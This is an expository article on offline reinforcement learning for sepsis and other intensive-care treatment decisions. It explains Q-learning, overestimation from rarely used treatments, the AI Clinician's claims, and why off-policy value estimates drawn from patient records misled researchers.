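# When Learned Treatment Policies Depart from Clinicians: Offline Reinforcement Learning in Intensive Care and Its Lessons for AI Alignment

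## How can a program learn treatment from past patients' records?

Offline reinforcement learning derives a rule for making a sequence of decisions from recorded data alone, without experimenting. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied it to the records of intensive care units, where staff log patients' measurements, drugs and outcomes in unusual detail. Much of this work concerns sepsis, and its best-known product is a 2018 program called the AI Clinician. Such programs recommend doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and their developers reported that patients would do better on the programs' recommendations than on their doctors' choices. Judging that claim requires knowing how much anyone can learn from records of past treatment about the effects of treating patients differently. A similar problem arises wherever developers train an AI system on human behaviour and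 then try to make it do better than people.

### Sepsis and its two contested treatments

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. It measures this dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4. An infected patient whose score rises by two points or more has sepsis, and more than 10% of such patients die in hospital. In septic shock, the severe form, even after enough fluid the patient needs drugs to keep the average pressure in the arteries (mean arterial pressure, or MAP) at 65 mm Hg, and has a raised level of lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. More than 40% of these patients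 die. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimates that there were 14.1 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2019 and 21.4 million in 2021, during the pandemic, when they made up nearly a third of all deaths.

In septic shock, the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs get too little blood. Fluids and vasopressors keep blood moving while antibiotics attack the infection. Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution called a crystalloid, refills the circulation and gives the heart more to pump. Vasopressors tighten the vessels, and the standard one is norepinephrine. The review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains that norepinephrine restores resistance in the arteries, moves pooled blood out of the veins towards the heart, and may make the heart contract a little harder.

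Too much fluid or too high a dose of vasopressors can harm patients. Vasopressors can deprive tissues of blood and disturb the heart's rhythm. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, report critics' argument that many patients in septic shock do not have low blood volume. In those patients, extra fluid swells the tissues and can reduce the oxygen that reaches them, even though it increases blood volume.

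The main international guidance on sepsis is the Society of Critical Care Medicine's revised *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which uses "suggest" for conditional recommendations and "recommend" for strong ones (Windsor, 2026). It suggests at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient, based on low-certainty evidence. If blood pressure stays low after the initial fluid, it suggests vasopressors, based on very low-certainty evidence, and allows fluid and vasopressors together for the most unstable patients. It recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets, based on moderate-certainty evidence, and suggests 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or older. Norepinephrine is the first-choice vasopressor, with vasopressin added if the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

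For a patient who has had the full 30 mL/kg and whose organs still lack blood, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the panel allows either because randomised trials in well-equipped hospitals found no difference in deaths between the two. In *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, a commentary whose lead author helped write the guidelines, Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026) concede that even the fixed initial volume of 30 mL/kg may overload some patients, and that randomised trials support only a minority of the guidelines' recommendations.

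Doctors make these choices many times a day with little to guide them, and they choose differently. Past records are useful because they show those different choices across thousands of patients, along with which patients lived.

### One patient as a Markov decision process

To use the records, a researcher first has to frame the problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process. An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who weighs 80 kg, arrives in intensive care with pneumonia, a MAP of 58 and a lactate twice the normal limit. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sets up sepsis care in a way that would fit her case, dividing each stay into four-hour blocks and treating each block as one decision.

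Her *state* is the summary of her condition at the start of a block. Gottesman and colleagues could draw on 47 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment in that block. They sorted fluid doses into five levels (none, plus the four quartiles of the doses doctors had given) and did the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations. The model left out antibiotics and all other treatments. The *transition* is the move to her next state, which depends partly on chance. After a litre of fluid, her blood pressure may rise to 66, or it may stay at 58 while more fluid collects in her lungs. The *Markov* assumption is that the odds of each next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state must already include anything in her history that affects those odds.

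The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Gottesman and colleagues set it to zero in every block but the last, where it was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. They could have also rewarded a healthy blood pressure along the way, but they point out that such short-term goals may not track survival closely. With their choice, the program has to learn which of a dozen or more decisions were good from a single number at the end.

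A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted total:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.95, survival thirteen blocks from now is worth 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51. Gottesman and colleagues used the same arithmetic to estimate the value of ordinary care. In their data, 21% of patients died and the average stay was thirteen blocks, so the doctors' average return was roughly 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30.

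A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the treatment to choose or a probability for each treatment. The *behaviour policy* is how clinicians actually treated patients, which researchers estimate from the records. If 1,000 patients had been in this woman's state and 600 of them got a moderate dose of fluid and no vasopressor, the estimated probability of that combination would be 0.6. The *learned policy* is the one the algorithm derives. A *departure* is a recommendation by the learned policy that differs from what clinicians usually do in that state.

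### Q-values and the Bellman equation

How does an algorithm get from a single number at the end of a stay to advice about the first four hours? It works backwards. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, ties each Q-value to the ones that come after it. For a policy that always takes the best available action it reads

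$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ runs over the treatments possible there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the chances of the transition. In words: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next.

Suppose the woman's doctors make only two decisions. At hour 0, they choose between fluid and a vasopressor. By hour 4, she is either stable or worse, and they choose again. She then lives or dies. The figures in this example are made up.

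| State at hour 4 | Second treatment | Chance of survival | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | No more fluid | 90% | 80 |
| Stable | More fluid | 80% | 60 |
| Worse | More fluid | 50% | 0 |
| Worse | More vasopressor | 60% | 20 |

Each Q-value in the table is just the average reward: a 90% chance of +100 and a 10% chance of −100 make 80. The best choice is worth 80 if she is stable and 20 if she is worse. Now step back to hour 0. Say fluid leaves her stable half the time and a vasopressor leaves her stable 70% of the time. Then

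- fluid first: 0.95 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 47.5
- vasopressor first: 0.95 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 58.9

and the learned policy starts with the vasopressor. Neither first step earned any reward of its own. The difference comes entirely from where each one tends to lead.

Q-values also depend on who makes the later decisions. If the clinicians in the records choose evenly between the two options every time, a stable patient has a value of 70 and a worse one 10, and the same first steps have Q-values of 38 and 49.4. Their average, about 44, is the value of the behaviour policy. The learned policy beats it by 15 points, and this improvement is real because every number in the table is true by construction.

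### Why rarely used treatments come out on top

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the true table. A program learning a video game can do this by playing repeatedly, and it can correct its mistakes because it acts on its estimates and sees the results. In intensive care, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, no one wishes to experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice. The program therefore has to learn offline, from records of treatment that other people chose.

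Most of the data come from three American databases. MIMIC-III, which Gottesman and colleagues used, holds intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-IV is its successor from the same hospital. The eICU database covers about 200,000 intensive care stays at about 200 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

These collections are large, but they contain few decisions for many combinations of condition and treatment. Gottesman and colleagues had records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, with about 250,000 decisions, each covering four hours. In one experiment they sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, which with 25 treatments gives 18,750 pairs of state and treatment. If doctors spread their choices evenly, each pair would have about thirteen decisions. But a few treatments account for most of the decisions in any one state, and many pairs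 have a handful of patients or none.

Return to the woman at hour 4, in the worse state, and add a third option: no treatment at all. Let its true chance of survival be 30%, for a Q-value of −40. Two patients in the records got no treatment in that state, and both happened to live. (With a 30% chance each, that happens about one time in eleven.) The estimated Q-value is now 100. The maximum in Bellman's equation picks it over the well-supported 20, and the error travels back to hour 0:

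- fluid first: 0.95 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100) = 85.5
- vasopressor first: 0.95 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100) = 81.7

The ranking has flipped, so the learned policy now starts with fluid, which more often makes her worse, and then withholds treatment if she does get worse. Its estimated value is 85.5, but its true value is 0.95 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × −40), or 19, less than half of what the clinicians achieve by choosing each action equally often.

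This results from taking a maximum as well as from bad luck. Chance errors can make a treatment look better or worse than it is, but taking a maximum favors the overestimates. Had both untreated patients died, the estimate would have been −100, the algorithm would not have selected that option, and no harm would have followed. Estimates for rare treatments also have larger errors. If 80% of patients survive, an average over 400 of them typically misses the true Q-value by about 4 points, and an average over four of them by about 40. Among 25 equally good treatments, the one with the highest estimate will therefore tend to be one that few patients received.

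If no patient received a treatment, there are no outcomes to average. Most recent methods estimate Q-values with a neural network, which produces a number for any pair of patient state and treatment, even one absent from the records. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and warned that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough similar cases. Taking the maximum then favors guesses that are too high, as it did with the two lucky survivors. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) adds that smaller datasets worsen the problem because they leave more actions unseen and networks extrapolate less reliably from them.

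More data of the same kind does not always help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), researchers trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative while its estimated Q-values were enormous, and adding recordings did not close the gap between them. An expert's recordings contain very little bad running, so the algorithm had little evidence that other movements fail. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on robust transfer from recorded data to live training, still treats errors in value estimates as the main problem for offline methods.

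Something similar happened when Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on real sepsis records. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the algorithm gives aggressive treatment a low Q-value. Hardly any went without treatment, so the records contained almost no deaths that would lower the Q-value of withholding it.

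A doctor would catch that departure, but the same arithmetic could also produce one that looks reasonable, such as a difference of half a litre of fluid for a moderately ill patient. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by forbidding departures. All the evidence in the database would support a policy that copied the clinicians exactly, but a learned policy can improve on clinicians only where it departs from them. The records show what clinicians did, so the further a policy departs from their decisions, the fewer patients' outcomes can be used to estimate its value, and the more the estimate depends on assumptions. Researchers call this kind of estimation off-policy evaluation.

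## What did the sepsis studies build, and what did they claim?

The AI Clinician's developers thought there were many useful ways to depart from how clinicians treat sepsis. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that decades of research have left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when, how to balance the two, and which measurements doctors should aim for. The developers trained the program to maximize survival because doctors who aim for better blood pressure and urine output often give extra fluid that harms the patient later.

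Randomised trials could settle some of this, but a trial usually compares two or three rules. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 treatments, so there are 25⁷⁵⁰ possible policies. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, write that records include patients too ill to enter a trial, and that for ethical reasons researchers can study some questions only in retrospect.

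Variation in treatment also helps the algorithm. If one doctor handles the first hours well and another handles the second day well, the algorithm can in principle combine the two approaches, even if no patient in the records received both. It can therefore learn without examples of ideal care, but it needs data on what the doctors were reacting to. Nemati and colleagues concede that the records often omit the reasons for a treatment and some of the facts that affected the outcome.

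### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the program in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and reserved 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units for the final test. The second set came from the Philips archive, of which the public eICU database is a sample. They excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive and their choices would have been bad examples for the program to learn from.

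For each patient, the researchers extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses, from a period of up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour blocks, averaging measurements such as heart rate and adding up quantities such as urine output. They then used an algorithm called k-means to group the blocks into 750 clusters of similar patient condition, and treated each cluster as a state. They wanted many states so that patients in the same state would be alike, but found that more than about 1,000 would leave too few patients in each. They added two more states for death and discharge.

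The actions were the same kind of 25 combinations that Gottesman and colleagues used, with every vasopressor converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

The grid's highest fluid level is so broad that 600 mL and three litres count as the same action. When the program picks a level, it suggests the median dose for that level.

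The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. With a discount factor of 0.99, survival thirteen blocks later is worth 88 points, compared with 51 under the factor of 0.95 in the earlier example. The researchers counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, to confine the program to treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

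They used *policy iteration* to find the best policy. It starts from an arbitrary policy, calculates the Q-values under that policy, switches to the highest-valued treatment in every state, and repeats until nothing changes. For the invented patient with pneumonia, the starting policy could be "always give fluid". Under that policy, her value at hour 4 is 60 if she is stable and 0 if she is worse, which makes fluid at hour 0 worth 28.5 and a vasopressor 39.9. The first round therefore changes every choice. The new policy gives a vasopressor at hour 0, then no more fluid if she is stable at hour 4 or a vasopressor if she is worse. The second round gives this policy a value of 58.9 and finds no better choice, so the procedure stops.

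The result varies with the clustering, so the researchers built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients, and used the other 20% to estimate how well each model's policy would do. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. They recalculated the estimate on many random resamples of patients to get a 95% confidence range for each policy, then selected the policy with the highest lower bound.

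Selecting by the lower bound penalises policies with high but uncertain estimates. But it still picks the maximum of 500 noisy estimates, and picking the maximum favoured the two lucky survivors in the earlier example. This made the second database an important check.

### Higher estimated survival, with less fluid and more vasopressor

Komorowski and colleagues tested the learned policy on the second database. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated its value at 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and the value of the clinicians' policy at 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8). The reward was survival to hospital discharge because the database had no 90-day outcomes.

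A rough conversion into deaths shows how large that gap is. If 92% of patients score +100 and 8% score −100, the average is 84, so a value of 84.5 implies that about 8% die, or fewer after allowing for the discount. In reality, 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The estimate therefore implies that the program would at least halve deaths from sepsis. The same paper notes that every new treatment tried over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce those deaths, so an estimate this good is a reason to examine the method closely.

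Some laboratory results reach doctors hours after staff take the sample, but the program had them immediately. When the researchers delayed those results by four hours, the estimate barely changed. The estimate also depends on a model of what clinicians usually do. When the researchers rebuilt that model 500 times from different clusterings, the learned policy's lower bound stayed above the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases.

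On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the program's policy. Doctors' doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time for vasopressors, often presumably because both were zero, and about 36% of the time for fluid. When vasopressor doses differed, the doctor had given less than recommended in 75% of cases. The median shortfall among patients given less than recommended was 0.13 µg per kg per minute, or about 10 µg of norepinephrine per minute for the 80 kg patient. When fluid doses differed, doctors had given more than recommended about as often as less, even though the program's average dose was lower.

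Komorowski and colleagues also compared the patients' actual outcomes. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations, and it rose the further the doses were above or below them. They took this as further support for the policy.

Publicity made the result sound more settled. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* presented the program as built from the records of 96,000 patients, although about four-fifths of those patients' records were used only to test it. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a trade press article, reported that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. The records cannot show that for any single decision, because they contain only the outcome of the treatment the doctor gave.

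In reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and described their program as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They also reported a test of their model of patients' progress. Simulated patients who received the clinicians' usual treatment died at a rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The match is good, but it tests the model where data are plentiful, and the learned policy's value depends on what happens where data are scarce.

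According to the same reply, more than 5% of the clinicians' recorded decisions matched the program's recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. The developers offered this as evidence of caution. In the other 237 states, however, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less. The training data contained roughly 260 decisions per state on average, so 5% would be about 13 decisions in an average state.

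### A neural network in place of the 750 states

Sorting patients into clusters loses information, since everyone in a cluster gets the same advice. A year before the *Nature Medicine* paper, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) tried to do without clusters. This earlier paper, which shares two authors with the later one, used 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, the same four-hour blocks and the same 25 combinations of treatment. But its neural network took each patient's 47 measurements directly and produced a Q-value for each treatment, so two patients with slightly different blood pressures could get different advice. The reward was +15 for leaving hospital alive and −15 for dying there.

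Their network is called a duelling double deep Q-network, and each word refers to a fix for a known problem. A plain deep Q-network fits its estimates to Bellman's equation, so it inherits the maximum that favours overestimates. The *double* version splits that maximum between two networks:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\; \theta'\big)$$

The main network, with weights $\theta$, selects the next treatment, and a second network, with weights $\theta'$, estimates that treatment's value. This reduces overestimates, because the second network may not overrate a treatment that the first overrates by chance. In practice, the second network is a lagging copy of the first, trained on the same patients, so it adds no information about outcomes missing from the records.

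The *duelling* part splits each Q-value into the worth of the patient's condition and the extra worth of the treatment:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

A patient about to go home has high Q-values whatever the doctor does next. Estimating the value of a patient's condition separately from the relative value of each treatment lets the network learn the first from all similar patients and use the second to capture the smaller differences between treatments. The researchers also penalised Q-values outside the range −15 to +15, since no patient's total reward could fall outside it.

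They trained one network on the raw measurements and another on a summary of them compressed by a separate network, an autoencoder. To estimate deaths under each policy, they estimated the policy's return from the records, then looked up the mortality associated with that return among patients under ordinary care.

| Policy | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.87 | 13.9% ± 0.5 |
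| Network on raw measurements | 10.16 | 12.8% ± 0.5 |
| Network on compressed summary | 10.73 | 11.2% ± 0.4 |

Raghu and colleagues claimed a possible reduction in mortality of 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, much smaller than the reduction claimed for the AI Clinician. The central estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the range comes from taking both margins of error to their extremes. The compressed-summary policy, which had the best estimated mortality, failed one of the paper's own tests on fluid. When the researchers compared patients by how closely their care had matched the policy's advice, those whose fluid doses differed more from it died less often.

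The programs also gave different advice on vasopressors. The AI Clinician would have nearly doubled the time patients spent on these drugs. The 2017 networks used them sparingly, much as doctors did, and the paper concluded that vasopressors may not be a good first response to sepsis. Both programs were trained on the same Boston database, and both were estimated to do better than the clinicians.

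In November 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) presented a second version, which added small rewards and penalties before the final outcome. The penalty was 0.125 points for each one-point rise in the SOFA score and up to 2 for a rise in lactate, compared with 15 for death. For the sickest patients, with SOFA scores above 15, the learned policy was quite unlike the doctors', and survival was not highest when the doctors' treatment was closest to it. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of data and advised against relying on the model for such patients. They also warned that their estimates of the policy's value might be unreliable.

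### Heparin, ventilators, steroids and insulin

Researchers have applied the same approach to many other decisions in intensive care, including when to add vasopressin in septic shock (the OVISS study). One of the first was how much heparin to give, since it prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. According to the review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, up to two-thirds of patients at one institution had received a suboptimal first dose.

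Nemati and colleagues took records of 4,470 patients from MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston database, and trained a network to choose among six heparin dose levels. The reward was based on a blood test of clotting time. It was close to +1 if the result was between 60 and 100 seconds and fell towards −1 outside that range. To judge the policy, they grouped recorded doses in a test set by their distance from the program's recommendation. Patients whose doses stayed closest to it had the highest rewards, while the average over all patients was negative. The researchers concluded that their approach outperforms clinical practice on average, but they had measured only clotting time, not clots or bleeding. A later heparin study, described in the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, did look at those complications, but it also compared patients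 by how far their doctors had departed from the program's recommendations.

Timing also matters when taking a patient off a ventilator, because waiting too long leads to more infections and delirium, while acting too early can mean putting the breathing tube back in. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a program to decide every ten minutes whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to use. The reward favored stable vital signs, less time on the ventilator and no reinsertion of the tube.

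On 664 test admissions, the best version of the program matched the hospital's ventilation decisions 85% of the time and its sedation decisions 58% of the time. No patient needed the breathing tube reinserted when all the ventilation decisions matched, and reinsertions became more common as the differences grew. The researchers had excluded patients who died or did not leave hospital successfully, so the program had no deaths to learn from. Its recommendations also changed considerably with the weights the researchers gave to different parts of the reward.

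Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built a program to choose a ventilator's settings for the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs between breaths, and the concentration of oxygen. It chose small breaths more often than doctors had. Like the AI Clinician's developers, they used the records to estimate how their program's policy would perform, and the estimate again favoured the program.

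The 2026 studies use newer algorithms but still evaluate their policies from records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, asked which patients with sepsis should receive steroids that calm the immune system, and how much. They trained a program on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 372 from eICU, with one decision a day for up to a week. It recommended steroids less often than doctors gave them. On the first day in the eICU group, it would have treated 21.5% of patients, while doctors treated 46.5%. A second model, fitted to the records, estimated each policy's return on the MIMIC-IV data at 1.94 for the program and 1.84 for the clinicians.

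This result has two problems. The researchers excluded everyone with no record of receiving steroids, whose outcomes could best have shown what happens without steroids. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the rewards. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, so the clinicians' average should be near 0.2. The researchers also tried a version with extra rewards for improving organ function and blood sugar, but those add at most 0.15 a day, which would raise the average to about 1.3 at most. Either the researchers rescaled the rewards without explaining it or the estimates are too high.

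Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 patients, mainly so that other researchers could train and test programs on them. Their own programs recommend keeping, changing or stopping the insulin infusion, and their reward is based on the next blood sugar reading. The programs scored higher than recorded care on the same kind of estimate that Zhang and colleagues used.

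Their main concern is that most work in the field, much of it built on the sepsis data that Raghu and colleagues prepared, cuts patients' stays into fixed blocks of time. Suppose the patient with pneumonia has a sudden fall in blood pressure an hour into a block, gets the vasopressor norepinephrine ten minutes later and recovers. The block will show the vasopressor and a fairly normal average pressure, but not the fall that prompted the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accept that their four-hour blocks are coarse, but defend them as a compromise between having enough data and following sudden changes. Frost and Harris instead placed a decision at each blood sugar measurement, when a doctor would be considering the dose. They trained the same algorithms on the same patients, once as if the decisions were evenly spaced and once with the real intervals, and got different policies.

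## How is an untried policy's value estimated, and why did the estimates mislead?

The AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5 came from the records of patients whose doctors had never seen its advice. Off-policy evaluation can produce such an estimate by reweighting, in which researchers find the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done and weight their outcomes to represent all the patients. Researchers can also fit a model of how each treatment affects patients and use it to calculate the policy's value. Some methods combine the two.

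### Reweighting the patients who happened to match

The reweighting method is called importance sampling. Write a patient's history $H$ as a run of states and treatments, with return $G(H)$ at the end. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of that history is

$$P_\pi(H) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The value of the learned policy $\pi_e$ is the average return over histories drawn from $P_e$, but the records contain histories drawn from $P_b$, the clinicians' behaviour policy. Multiplying and dividing by $P_b$ turns one average into the other:

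$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_H P_b(H)\,\frac{P_e(H)}{P_b(H)}\,G(H)$$

The ratio in the middle is the patient's weight. The terms for how the body responds to treatment are the same above and below the line, so they cancel and leave

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The method is attractive because it requires knowing only how likely each policy was to choose the treatments in the record, not how sepsis progresses.

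Suppose the records hold 2,000 patients like the invented pneumonia patient from earlier, and at each of two decisions their doctors chose between two treatments with equal probability. The learned policy gives a vasopressor first, then withholds further fluid from patients who are stable and gives more vasopressor to those who are worse. A history that matches the policy at both decisions has a weight of (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.5), or 4, and every other history has a weight of 0. About 500 patients match, of whom 405 live and 95 die. The estimate is 4 × 0.95 × (405 − 95) × 100 ÷ 2,000, or 58.9, which equals the policy's true value.

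Chance can upset this. If 550 patients had matched, with the same proportion surviving, the estimate would have been 64.8 even though nobody did any better. Weighted importance sampling, the version that the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted version gives 58.9 in both cases, and its estimates always fall within the range of outcomes that patients actually had. However, it has some bias in small samples. With a single matching patient, for example, the estimate is just that patient's outcome. When Gottesman and colleagues tried the unweighted version on their sepsis records, the results were wrong by many orders of magnitude on a scale that runs from −100 to +100. The weighted version gave plausible numbers, but they warned that such large errors in the unweighted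 version should lower confidence in the weighted one.

Both versions assume that clinicians sometimes give each treatment the learned policy would choose, and that there is no unmeasured confounding (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*).

### A few dozen patients out of 3,855

How much evidence survives the weighting? The usual measure is the effective sample size:

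$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if $n$ patients have equal weights and the rest have none, and it is less than $n$ if those $n$ weights are unequal. For 100 patients, 99 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² ÷ 10,099, or about four.

Most learned policies in this field are deterministic, meaning that they choose one treatment in each state, and a single mismatch then reduces a patient's weight to zero. Three days of care contain 18 four-hour decisions. If matches at different steps are independent, the share of patients who match throughout is the chance of a match at one step raised to the 18th power. For a test set of 3,855 patients, that gives:

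| Match with clinicians at each step | Histories that match throughout | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16% | 6 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 69 |
| 90% | 15% | 580 |
| 95% | 40% | 1,530 |

A policy that agrees with doctors 70% of the time sounds conservative, yet six patients can say almost nothing about its effect on survival.

On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, a number that Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, summed up as "only a few dozen". They used "effective sample size" for this count. The formula above would give a smaller number if the 25 weights were unequal, as they probably were. With 25 patients, of whom about 80% survive, an estimate is typically off by about 16 points before discounting, equivalent to eight percentage points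 of mortality.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 in the whole data set, because a shorter stay has fewer chances to include a mismatch. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment kept only 167 patients, with stays averaging six blocks.

The same selection made a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors score higher, by one weighted estimate, than every other policy that Gottesman and colleagues tested, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment kept any weight, and they were mostly not very ill. In principle, a very sick patient who went untreated would get an enormous weight and correct the imbalance, but this fails if the records contain no such patient.

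Doctors' fluid doses were very close to the AI Clinician's recommendations about 36% of the time. If each decision matched independently at that rate, probably none of the 79,073 test admissions would match throughout an 18-decision history. The true number was surely higher because matches cluster, as when a patient needs neither fluids nor vasopressors for days. But Komorowski and colleagues did not report an effective sample size, so readers could not tell how many patients the estimate of 84.5 was based on.

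Tang and Wiens (2021) explain in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often avoid the zeros by "softening" the policy before they evaluate it. A softened policy might choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24. Every patient then has some weight, but often a negligible one. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment 70% of the time and a particular alternative 10% of the time. A patient who receives that alternative once has about 1/340 of the weight of an otherwise identical patient who received the recommended treatment instead. After softening, a count of non-zero weights would include every patient, however small their weight, so the formula matters more.

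Effective samples can be small even when patient histories are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested learned policies for preventing clots after a stroke on 44,894 patients in a Korean registry, with two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee attributes this to uneven use of treatments. Doctors gave one of the six options to only 2.5% of patients, and a patient whose rare treatment matches the policy's choice gets a large weight.

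A cruder remedy is to cap the weights so that a few patient histories do not dominate the estimate. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reduces the top 0.1% of weights to the value at the 99.9th percentile. Capping makes the estimate less variable, but it also gives more influence to patients who received ordinary treatment, so the estimate is less informative about the effects of departing from it.

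### Calculating the value from a fitted model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights altogether. It uses a version of Bellman's equation without the maximum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

The sum averages over the treatments the policy under test would choose next. Researchers fit a function to the immediate rewards, use it to compute targets one decision further back, fit it again to those targets, and repeat until they have covered a typical stay. The policy's estimated value is then the function's average over patients' first states.

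Of the 2,000 invented patients, 500 matched the policy at both decisions, but the method also uses patients who matched it at only one. It uses all 1,000 patients who received a vasopressor first to estimate what that treatment leads to. For the decision at hour 4, it uses the 600 stable patients who got no more fluid and the 400 worse patients who got more vasopressor, whatever their first treatment was. Combining these results gives an estimate of 58.9.

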